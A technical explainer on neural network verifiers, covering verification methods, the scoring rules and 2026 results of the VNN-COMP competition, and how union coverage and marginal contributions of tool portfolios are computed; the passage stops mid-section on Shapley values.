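# How neural network verifiers are compared, and what the union of their results shows

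## What is a neural network verifier asked to do, and when is a task complete?

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a property, and tries either to prove that the network always has the property or to find an input on which it does not. Testing alone cannot give such a proof, because a network can pass a million tests and still fail on an input nobody tried, which may look harmless. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes a network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one.

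More than a dozen verifiers now exist. None completes every task that researchers set it, so researchers compare verifiers by counting the tasks each one completes within a time limit, mainly in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. These counts don't show whether two verifiers with equal totals completed the same tasks. If the tasks differ, a user with both verifiers would complete more tasks than with either one alone. How many more depends on what a task is and what counts as completing one.

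### Networks and properties

For a verifier, a network is a function $N:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$ that turns $n$ input numbers into $m$ output numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is active when it lets its input through and inactive when it outputs zero. If the state of every neuron is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and most verification methods use this in some way.

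A property pairs a set $X$ of inputs with a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs. It holds when the network $N$ maps every input in $X$ to an output in $Y$, written $N(X)\subseteq Y$. An input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$ is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the property.

Take the local robustness of an image classifier. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, write it as follows, for an image $x_0$ and a small number $\epsilon$:

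$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon:\quad \arg\max_i N(x')_i=\arg\max_i N(x_0)_i$$

The norm $\|x'-x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input value, so $X$ is a box around the image in which all pixels may change at once, each by up to $\epsilon$. The operator $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest score. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of such tasks in which each image has 3,072 input values and $\epsilon$ is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define robustness using the image's true label instead of the network's own answer. If the network misclassifies the original image, the property fails under their definition but may still hold under the formula above.

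The property is local because nobody can write down the global one. An engineer would like to prove that the network recognises a pedestrian in every image that contains one. But, as Lemesle and colleagues point out, how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels is an open question, and people train networks because they have no such definition.

Networks that control something are easier to write rules for, since their inputs are physical quantities. The standard case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, an early prototype of which used 45 small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested its verifier on these networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls them the field's oldest benchmark, meaning a set of related tasks. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers.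 Its five inputs are the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It returns five scores, one for each piece of advice the system can give: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

Property 1 of this set concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft. With $\rho$ for the distance between the two, it reads:

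$$\rho\ge 55947.691,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge 1145,\quad v_{\text{int}}\le 60\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{score of clear-of-conflict}\le 1500$$

The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so the rule favors "clear of conflict" in a harmless situation but does not by itself guarantee that the system will issue it. Property 3 covers a dangerous situation. If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Of the ten properties, the competition applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 to one network each, which makes $4\times45+6=186$ tasks.

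A task is one network, one property and one time limit, which VNN-COMP calls an instance. The time limit is part of the definition because the same network and property can be open in one comparison and solved in another that allows more time. According to Ladner and colleagues, verifying the ACAS Xu set originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, whereas VNN-COMP 2026 allowed 116 seconds per task so that the whole set would fit into six hours.

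### An example with two neurons

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate their verifier NeuralSAT on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, two ReLU neurons $x_3$ and $x_4$, and one output $x_5$:

$$x_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5x_1+0.5x_2+1),\qquad x_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad x_5=-x_3+x_4-1$$

The property is that $x_5\le 0$ whenever $-1\le x_1\le 1$ and $-2\le x_2\le 2$.

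The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which replaces every value with a range and pushes the ranges forward through the network. The sum inside $x_3$ lies between −0.5 and 2.5, so $x_3$ lies between 0 and 2.5. The sum inside $x_4$ lies between −4 and 2, so $x_4$ lies between 0 and 2. The output is largest when $x_3$ is smallest and $x_4$ is largest, which gives $-0+2-1=1$. This gives the bound $x_5\le 1$, but the property requires $x_5\le 0$, so the bound neither proves nor refutes the property. No input produces an output of 1, because $x_4=2$ only at $x_1=1$, $x_2=2$, while $x_3=0$ requires $x_2\le -1$. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although they share their inputs.

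Now split on $x_4$. Every input leaves this neuron either inactive or active, so it is enough to prove the property in both cases.

If $x_4$ is inactive, then $x_4=0$ and $x_5=-x_3-1$. Since $x_3$ cannot be negative, $x_5$ is at most −1, and this case is done.

If $x_4$ is active, then $x_1+x_2>1$. As $x_1$ is at most 1, $x_2$ must be above 0, and the sum inside $x_3$ is then above $-0.5+0+1=0.5$. So $x_3$ is active as well. Both neurons now have a fixed state, and the network becomes linear:

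$$x_5=-(-0.5x_1+0.5x_2+1)+(x_1+x_2-1)-1=1.5x_1+0.5x_2-3$$

Its largest value, at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, is −0.5, so the property holds in this second case too, and therefore everywhere in the input box. Plain intervals would have given only $x_5\le 0.5$ here, so the proof required both the split and the exact linear expression.

A task can also end when the verifier finds an input that violates the property. Suppose the property for the same network is that $x_5>0$ for all these inputs. The input $x_1=-1$, $x_2=2$ gives $x_5=-3.5$, so the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once.

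### Possible outcomes, soundness and completeness

A verifier may return "verified", which claims that no counterexample exists, or "falsified", in which case it has to supply a counterexample. It may also return "unknown", as interval arithmetic would have to do in the example. Otherwise, it runs out of time or fails with an error, for instance because it does not support an operation in the network. A task is complete only when the verifier returns a correct "verified" or "falsified" within the time limit, and VNN-COMP gives no points for any other outcome.

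In tool output, "unsat" means verified and "sat" means falsified, because the task file describes a counterexample. For local robustness, a counterexample is an image inside the box that the network assigns to another class, so "unsat" means that no such image exists.

A counterexample is easier to check than a claim that a property has been verified. It is a list of numbers, and a user can check it by running the network on those numbers, although rounding can make borderline cases unclear. A "verified" result usually comes with nothing that a user could check in a similar way. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring tools to produce proofs of such results as a longer-term goal.

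A verifier is sound if it never claims that a false property holds. It is complete if it would settle every task it supports, given unlimited time; Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe this as never returning unknown. Some tools at VNN-COMP 2026 lack one or the other by design. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, is incomplete. It looks for a counterexample, then computes bounds once without splitting, and returns unknown if the bounds are too loose. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, estimates the range of the outputs from sampled and optimised points and reports "unsat" if that estimate excludes a violation. Since the points may miss the true extremes, its own description calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

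Completeness in this sense is a poor guide to whether a verifier will solve a task within the time limit. If the limit is 116 seconds, a complete verifier that would need a year to decide a property leaves the task unsolved, as does a tool that crashes.

Soundness is always relative to a particular arithmetic. Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. The verifier PyRAT accounts for this by using the most pessimistic rounding for every operation, but only on a CPU, and users can turn this mode off for speed. Cordeiro and colleagues point out more generally that the deployed implementation may not compute quite the same function as the network a tool verifies.

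### How hard the problem is

Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues stated in 2017. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given the right hint, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No known algorithm solves them all in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

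Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, did not doubt the result but found flaws in the proof, and their repairs are informative. To show that the problem lies in NP, the original argument guesses a counterexample and runs the network on it. It gives no reason why the guessed numbers should be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange guess the state of every neuron instead and leave the rest to linear programming, which takes polynomial time. So the difficulty sits in the neurons whose state is open, and if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed bound, the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time. (The missing limit on the size of a counterexample then follows as a by-product.)

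The other half of the proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part logical clauses. The proof builds a network that encodes the clauses. The original version of this half was flawed because real inputs can take values between true and false, and the network let some of these through. Sälzer and Lange fix this and show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. For one VNN-COMP benchmark, Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and used the same idea to turn each into a one-layer network, so the correct answers are known in advance.

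The practical consequences are limited. Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no verifier will be both exact and fast on all tasks. A naive method that tries both states of each of $n$ neurons must check $2^n$ cases, which for an ACAS Xu network is $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Yet Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks at a time when dedicated tools could handle perhaps a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. They found that the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. Often a neuron never changes state within the input set, so the verifier doesn't need to split it into two cases. At VNN-COMP 2026, SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 main-track tasks without any splitting.

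Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. ReLUSplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which fewer neurons have a settled state, and the same property becomes harder to verify. NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks, so we can't infer from it how long a particular task will take or whether two verifiers will fail to solve the same tasks.

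### The families of methods

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer. Intervals are its crudest form. Better versions carry linear functions of the inputs instead of plain numbers. If the sum $h$ inside a neuron can range from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, its state is open, and the method encloses the neuron between two straight lines:

$$\alpha h\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(h)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(h-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

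Any slope $\alpha$ in that range is valid, but some give much tighter limits than others. In the two-neuron network, the lower line for $x_3$ and the upper line for $x_4$ give an upper limit on $x_5$ of 1 when $\alpha=0$ and 1/6 when $\alpha=1$. When $\alpha=2/3$, the $x_2$ terms cancel, leaving $x_5\le\tfrac{2}{3}(x_1-1)\le 0$, which proves the property without a split. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find good slopes.

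When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound. It splits the task into subproblems, computes bounds for each, discards those it can prove, and splits the rest again until none are left or it finds a counterexample. A split may fix the state of a neuron, as in the example, or cut the input box in two. The number of subproblems can double with each round, so tools choose the next split carefully, for instance by estimating how much splitting each open neuron would improve the bounds.

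Mixed-integer programming (MIP) rewrites the network as linear constraints with one yes-or-no variable $\delta$ for each open neuron. Write $h$ for $x_1+x_2-1$, which ranges from −4 to 2. The constraints for $x_4$ are then:

$$x_4\ge 0,\quad x_4\ge h,\quad x_4\le 2\delta,\quad x_4\le h+4(1-\delta),\quad \delta\in\{0,1\}$$

Setting $\delta=0$ forces $x_4=0$, and $\delta=1$ forces $x_4=h$, so the encoding is exact. The user adds the negated property, $x_5>0$, and runs a general optimisation program such as Gurobi on all the constraints. If the program reports that no solution exists, the property holds. The numbers 2 and 4 come from the bounds on $h$, and loose bounds make the solver slow.

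Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solving combines a logic solver, which assigns true or false to statements such as "this neuron is active", with an arithmetic solver, which checks whether those assignments are possible. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs. It lets a trial solution temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits on a neuron only when repairs keep failing. NeuralSAT adds a technique from logic solvers that records why a branch failed. In the example, once the inactive case yields no counterexample, NeuralSAT records that $x_4$ must be active and does not revisit the inactive case.

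Reachable-set methods enclose all possible outputs $N(X)$ in a geometric shape and compare that shape with $Y$. A zonotope is a centre plus a number of directions, each scaled by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Different neurons share coefficients, which preserves much of the dependence between neurons that intervals lose. For $x$ between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2 for $x-x$, while a zonotope gives 0. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes. A star set adds linear constraints on the coefficients. nnenum and NNV use star sets. On some networks, NNV can compute the reachable set exactly and then return all counterexamples.

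Counterexample search looks for an input in $X$ whose output violates the property. Projected gradient descent starts from a point in $X$ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, returning it to $X$ whenever it leaves. Other searches sample many points. Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists, and one VNN-COMP benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains networks with deliberately planted counterexamples that such searches tend to miss.

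Few tools belong to only one family. NNV, for instance, first searches for counterexamples by sampling, then tries a coarse reachable set, then a finer one, and finally attempts the exact computation.

Researchers disagree about whether these methods count as model checking. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the term as another name for automated verification, which would cover every complete method above. Lemesle and colleagues keep to the older sense, in which a model checker represents a program as a system of states and transitions and checks whether that system satisfies a formal property. They distinguish it from abstract interpretation, the over-approximating approach behind PyRAT. Networks don't fit the older sense well, because they typically have no loops and allocate no memory. Sälzer and Lange explain that reachability is difficult in a state-based program because of the length of the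 path to a bad state, whereas a network has a given number of layers and the difficulty comes from the breadth of its continuous input space. A software model checker can still check a network if someone first writes the network as program code.

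## How does the yearly competition compare the tools?

VNN-COMP runs every verifier on a common set of tasks, on machines that cost the same, and awards points for correct answers. The final ranking also depends on rules about time limits, penalties and weights. Anyone combining the results of several tools has to know which rules affect the list of solved tasks and which affect only the score. Most of these rules can be explained by following a single task, in this case one from safeNLP, the largest benchmark of 2026, with 1,080 of the 3,373 tasks on the main track.

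### From a proposal to a task

Marco Casadio and three colleagues proposed safeNLP because the field had no agreed benchmark for networks that process language. One of its two data sets is about users who ask a chatbot whether it is human, a question that EU law requires the chatbot to answer honestly. Casadio's team turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers with the help of a language model, and a small network with 128 hidden ReLU neurons classifies each list as positive or negative. To make a property, they take a sentence from the positive class, make variants by changing characters, changing words or rephrasing it, and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The property holds if the network classifies every point in the box as positive.

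The proposers submit two files per task. One contains the network in ONNX, an exchange format that most machine-learning software can write. The other contains the property in VNN-LIB, a text format that describes what a counterexample would look like. For a safeNLP task, the VNN-LIB file gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the 30 inputs and adds the condition that the network chooses the negative class. For an image classifier with 100 classes, the condition lists 99 alternatives, one for each wrong class the network could choose.

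The proposers also set the time limit, which is 20 seconds per task for safeNLP. The rules allow the limits within one benchmark to add up to at most six hours, and safeNLP's $1080\times 20$ seconds is exactly that. Two benchmarks exceeded the cap in 2026, LinearizeNN with a total of 15 hours and ml4acopf with 11.5. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace has only six tasks, with an average limit of an hour each, while the team behind the tool CORA gives each of its 180 tasks 30 seconds to encourage fast verification. A tool may therefore have had 20 seconds or an hour for a task that its total counts as solved.

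Benchmarks are due before tools. For 2026, the *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set a deadline of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final tool scripts, so teams had several weeks to adjust their tools to each benchmark, as the rules permit. To keep teams from adjusting to individual tasks, VNN-COMP asks benchmark proposers for a program that generates new tasks from a random seed. Teams also choose their settings before they see the final tasks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

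Brix, Müller and colleagues report in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that many of the most successful tools have a range of modes, and that performance can vary widely depending on which is chosen. A competition result therefore shows how a tool performs when its developers have configured it for that benchmark. A user with a new network and no inside knowledge of the tool may get worse results from it. NeuralSAT is an exception because its team runs it without tuning.

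### Machines, start-up time and the run itself

Each team picks one of three machine types from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card (GPU), another has 32 processors and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the last has 8 processors and a GPU with 16 GB. All three cost about three dollars an hour in 2022 (Müller, Brix and colleagues, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, 2022). Matching the machines on price is a compromise, because no single machine would be fair to both tools that use bound propagation, which runs well on a GPU, and tools that solve many small linear programs, which gain more from extra processors. By 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used the machine with 32 processors and a GPU. The three that went without a GPU (SuperSimple, nnenum and SobolBox) finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

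Each team submits a link to its code and scripts that install the tool, prepare a task and run it. The evaluation system starts a fresh machine, installs the tool and calls the run script once per task, passing it the network file, the property file and the time limit. It stops the tool when the time is up.

Each tool restarts for every task, so its running time includes start-up steps such as loading software libraries and acquiring a GPU. The organisers estimate this start-up time by running each tool on trivial networks and taking its shortest time. In 2026 the estimates ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. On a safeNLP task, which has a 20-second limit, ACT would spend more than half of the time starting up, so the organisers adjust the limit for each tool's overhead. Müller and colleagues justify the correction on the grounds that users ordinarily start a tool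 once and then check many properties.

Brix and colleagues call the measurement flawed because it adds noise, and on easy tasks the overhead can be larger than the verification time. They also criticise the separate time limit for each task, because it means a tool does best if it keeps trying until time runs out. Someone with thousands of properties to check would rather have a tool that recognises a hopeless case early and moves on.

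The organisers generally don't know the true answer to a task in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample must provide it. Its answer counts as correct only if the counterexample passes the organisers' check. If no tool produces a valid counterexample, "verified" counts as correct. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 1,080 tasks, verifying 418 properties and falsifying 662.

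### Two tracks

Since 2024, the competing teams have voted on which of two tracks each benchmark joins, so they can influence what the competition measures. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if at least one team but fewer than half do. In 2026, every benchmark got at least one vote. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks, and the extended track had six with 245.

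The organisers score both tracks by the same rule but rank them separately. Only six tools appear in the extended ranking for 2026: α,β-CROWN (600 points, the maximum), Vibecheck (574.0), PyRAT (478.0), NNV (271.3), N2v (178.0) and CORA (158.0). Four of the six extended benchmarks exist only in the new version of the VNN-LIB format, which may have prevented some tools from entering.

### From answers to a score

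A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150. Any other outcome earns nothing and costs nothing. If tool $t$ gives $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers on benchmark $b$, its points are

$$P_{t,b}=10\,c-150\,w .$$

The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and they enter a zero for any tool with negative points:

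$$S_{t,b}=100\cdot\frac{\max(P_{t,b},\,0)}{\max_{s}P_{s,b}} .$$

The total score is the sum of $S_{t,b}$ over all benchmarks, so the maximum on the 2026 regular track was 2,400.

One wrong answer cancels the points from fifteen correct ones. If a tool's answers are right with probability $p$, it gains points on average only when $10p-150(1-p)>0$, that is, when $p$ exceeds 15/16, or about 94%. The formula gives the same points for a proof as for a guess that nobody refuted. SobolBox, whose "verified" answers are unproven, received the full 100 points on both LinearizeNN and TLLVerifyBench, where the organisers scored all its answers as correct. On cGAN, a benchmark of image-generating networks, it gave 19 correct answers and two wrong ones, which makes $190-300=-110$ points and a score of zero.

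The scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. The control benchmark cersyve has 12 tasks, so each is worth 8.3 points to a tool that solves them all. A safeNLP task is worth 0.09 points, so solving one more cersyve task adds as much to a tool's score as solving 90 more safeNLP tasks.

A tool can also score 100 without solving every task. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 36 of 45 tasks and received 100 because no other tool did better. On a benchmark of robustly trained image classifiers, solving 38 of 60 tasks was enough for a score of 100. Tasks that no tool solves don't affect the scores.

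A tool's score on a benchmark depends on how well the best tool does, so a tool can lose points without solving fewer tasks. On the vision-transformer benchmark ViT, α,β-CROWN verified 123 of 200 properties and would have scored 100, but ACT claimed to verify all 200, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5. ACT's claims stand because no one produced a counterexample to any of them, although the benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

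### How the rules reached this form

The first edition, in 2020, had no scoring. Eight teams ran five benchmarks on their own computers and reported the results. According to Brix and colleagues, the teams' machines had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory, so nobody could compare the running times, and the organisers declared no winner.

In 2021 the organisers began running the tools themselves. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes the first edition to use ONNX and VNN-LIB files, cloud machines and a points system. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 100 for a wrong one, but it earned only 1 point for a counterexample that random tests or a simple attack could also find. The fastest tool on each solved task received 2 extra points, more than the answer itself earned on an easy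 counterexample, and the next fastest received 1.

The table compares the editions whose rules are described here. The penalty rose and the speed bonus disappeared at some point between the 2022 and 2025 editions.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 teams, no ranking | 12 teams | 11 teams | 7 ranked tools | 13 ranked tools |
| Scored benchmarks | none (5 run) | 8 | 12 | 16 regular, 9 extended | 24 regular, 6 extended |
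| Machines | the teams' own | 2 cloud types | 5 cloud types | 3 cloud types | 3 cloud types |
| Correct proof | – | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct counterexample | – | 10, or 1 if easy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | – | −100 | −100 | −150 | −150 |
| Speed bonus | – | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | none | none |
| If tools disagree | – | majority vote | valid counterexample decides | valid counterexample decides | valid counterexample decides |

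The majority vote of 2021 was the weakest of these rules, because it could overrule a lone tool with a genuine counterexample if enough others had wrongly "verified" the property. ERAN and OVAL shared third place that year because their order depended on the voting scheme and on how the organisers measured start-up time. Since 2022, a valid counterexample has decided the result, which required a standard format for counterexamples. In 2022 the organisers also stopped separating easy counterexamples from hard ones.

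The overhead measurement became far less important once the competition dropped the speed bonus. When a 2-point bonus depended on fractions of a second, an error in that measurement could change the ranking. In 2021, for instance, some tools took longer to start in GPU mode than in CPU mode, and the correction used the shorter time, which put GPU mode at a disadvantage. Now the measurement only adjusts the time limit. The change also makes the scores more useful for studying which tools solve which tasks, since the points no longer include a bonus for speed.

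The runs have become easier to repeat. In 2021 the organisers spent two weeks running the tools and had to debug many of them with the teams. In 2022 an automatic system replaced this process and let teams test their tools as often as they liked on the machines used for the final evaluation. For 2026 the organisers published the system's code, partly because the cloud bill grows with every tool and benchmark. Teams can now test their tools on their own servers.

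The largest change of 2026 is to the property format. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no well-defined syntax and no standard program to read it, so each team wrote its own reader, and the readers accepted slightly different files. The format also couldn't express some properties, so some benchmark proposers changed the networks that the tools have to verify. In LinearizeNN, the permitted range of the output depends on the input, so the proposers added connections that copy the network's inputs to its output layer. The property in ml4acopf, a benchmark about power grids, needed sines and cosines, so the proposers built them into the network.

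VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar and typed variables, permits nonlinear operations, and allows a property to refer to several networks or to one network several times. A monotonicity property, for example, compares the outputs of one network on two different inputs. Every benchmark on the 2026 regular track came in both the old and new versions of VNN-LIB, and tools used the old version when they could not read something in the new one. The organisers plan to move completely to the new version in 2027. They also tightened the check on counterexamples in 2026 by removing the numerical tolerance on inputs.

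With so many changes, totals from different years are not comparable. Brix and colleagues add that running a new tool on old benchmarks wouldn't measure progress well either, because some tools are heavily adapted to their own year's benchmarks.

### The 2026 ranking

Ladner and colleagues report the following scores for the regular track. The table also lists the number of tasks each tool solved and the number of penalties it received.

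| Place | Tool | Score | Solved (of 3,373) | Share solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 52.7% | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 60.7% | 0 |
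| 8 | N2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 49.7% | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 46.2% | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 40.9% | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 16.6% | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 7.5% | 955 |

α,β-CROWN has won every edition shown in the rules table that had a ranking. It lost 56 of the 2,400 possible points in 2026, nearly all of them on ViT and SoundnessBench. Vibecheck, which came second, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant from Anthropic, and it combines most of the established methods, from zonotopes and star sets to mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. Bak is also one of the competition's general chairs. Other organisers enter tools as well, among them Tobias Ladner with CORA and Konstantin Kaulen with SuperSimple.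 That makes it important that outsiders can check the outcome, and the organisers publish each tool's result files and the scoring scripts.

The first four places are the same whether tools are ranked by score or by number of solved tasks, but the lower places differ. Bright solved 57 more tasks than NNV and 272 more than CORA, but finished behind both. It competed on only 11 of the 24 benchmarks, while NNV scored on 19. In addition, 937 of Bright's 2,048 solved tasks came from safeNLP, which can contribute no more than 100 points. Brix and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking favours tools that support every benchmark. They consider this a useful incentive for developers, but worry that the work involved may discourage new teams. Support for many benchmarks may not matter at all to a user with one kind of network.

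Agate came last mainly because of a last-minute bug, not its method. Its author, David Shriver, reports that the bug made the tool's counterexamples invalid, and the penalties cancelled the points it had earned for verifying 254 properties.

### When the score and the count disagree

On SoundnessBench, which contains planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 tasks and got the other one wrong, earning $590-150=440$ points. Vibecheck solved 53 and got none wrong, earning 530. This was the highest total, so Vibecheck scored 100 and α,β-CROWN scored $100\cdot 440/530=83.0$, although α,β-CROWN had solved six more tasks.

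If α,β-CROWN had returned "unknown" on the task it got wrong, it would have scored 100 and Vibecheck 89.8. The single error changed the difference between their scores by about 27 points, but α,β-CROWN still won overall by 65 points. Whether the penalty is too harsh depends on the purpose. An engineer who needs a guarantee may well prefer 53 correct answers to 60 answers with one error, especially since the tool's output doesn't show which answer is wrong.

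NeuralSAT's result on safeNLP is more extreme. It solved 963 of 1,080 tasks, or 89.2%, and received 86 penalties:

$$10\times 963-150\times 86=9630-12900=-3270 .$$

Its score was therefore zero. SobolBox, which solved 203 tasks and made no errors, scored 18.8. Similarly, nnenum solved 841 tasks but scored 2.9 after 54 penalties, while the baseline tool SuperSimple solved 823 without a penalty and scored 76.2.

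NeuralSAT lost a place in the overall ranking because of its zero on safeNLP. If it had returned "unknown" on those 86 tasks, it would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP, for a total of 1814.7, just ahead of PyRAT's 1813.6. Its last 20 or so errors did not change its score, because 65 were enough to push the points below zero.

A tool receives one of these penalties either for claiming to prove a false property or for reporting "falsified" without a valid counterexample, and the organisers count both in the same column. A user can catch an invalid counterexample far more easily than a false proof, so the 86 penalties alone don't show how dangerous NeuralSAT's errors would have been in use.

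Any measure of what several tools can do together has to start from the tasks they solved, because scaled scores cannot be added up across tools. This leaves out the penalties. On safeNLP, for example, NeuralSAT would add its 963 correct answers to the pool, and also its 86 rejected answers unless someone filters them out.

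## How is union coverage calculated, and what does it measure?

To combine several tools, start with a list of the tasks that each one solved, leaving out the answers that the organisers rejected. Write $I$ for the set of all tasks in a comparison, $T$ for the pool of tools and $R_t$ for the tasks that tool $t$ solves. The number of tasks that at least one tool solves is the size of the union of these lists:

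$$u(T)=\Big|\bigcup_{t\in T}R_t\Big|$$

Union coverage is this number divided by the number of tasks, $u(T)/|I|$. The best single tool is the one with the longest list, and the coverage gap is the union coverage minus that tool's own coverage:

$$\text{gap}(T)=\frac{u(T)-\max_{t}|R_t|}{|I|}$$

If the gap is zero, the best tool solves every task that any tool in the pool solves, and the others can at most save time. The marginal contribution of a tool is the number of tasks that the union loses without it:

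$$\mathrm{MC}_t=u(T)-u(T\setminus\{t\})$$

This equals the number of tasks that $t$ solves and no other tool in the pool does. The marginal contributions of all tools therefore add up to the number of tasks that exactly one tool solves.

### Three tools and ten tasks

In this invented example, tool A is a general verifier, B is a slightly weaker verifier of the same kind, and C only searches for counterexamples. V means the tool verified the property, F means it falsified the property, and a dash means it did neither.

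| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F | F | V | V | V | V | V | – | – | – | 7 |
| B | F | F | V | V | V | V | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| C | F | – | – | – | – | – | – | F | F | – | 3 |

A is the best single tool, with a coverage of 70%. Together the tools solve nine tasks, so union coverage is 90% and the gap is 20 percentage points. C ranks last but has the highest marginal contribution, 2, because no other tool solves tasks 8 and 9. A's marginal contribution is 1 (task 7), and B's is 0. Adding C to A gains two tasks, while adding B gains none, although B solves twice as many tasks as C.

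Real competitions have produced similar cases, including one among SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Xu, Hutter and colleagues report in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* that the solver TTS won a silver medal in 2007 with 39 solved tasks, while Minisat took bronze with 72. TTS had solved 12 tasks that no other entrant solved, and the scoring scheme at the time rewarded that. The SAT competition dropped the scheme for 2009, and VNN-COMP gives no extra credit for solving tasks that other entrants cannot.

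Tasks that only one tool solves can be common. Leeson and Dwyer (2022) report in *Algorithm Selection for Software Verification using Graph Neural Networks* that nearly 10% of about 15,000 tasks in a competition for verifiers of ordinary software were solved by only one tool. Of the 20 tools for C programs, 19 solved at least four tasks that no other tool could.

### Near-identical tools and the Shapley value

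A tool's marginal contribution depends on which other tools are in the pool. If someone adds an exact copy of C, the union still has nine tasks, but removing C no longer shrinks it, because the copy still solves tasks 8 and 9. C's marginal contribution falls from 2 to 0, and the copy's is also 0. A user who then discarded every tool with a marginal contribution of zero would keep only A and lose tasks 8 and 9.

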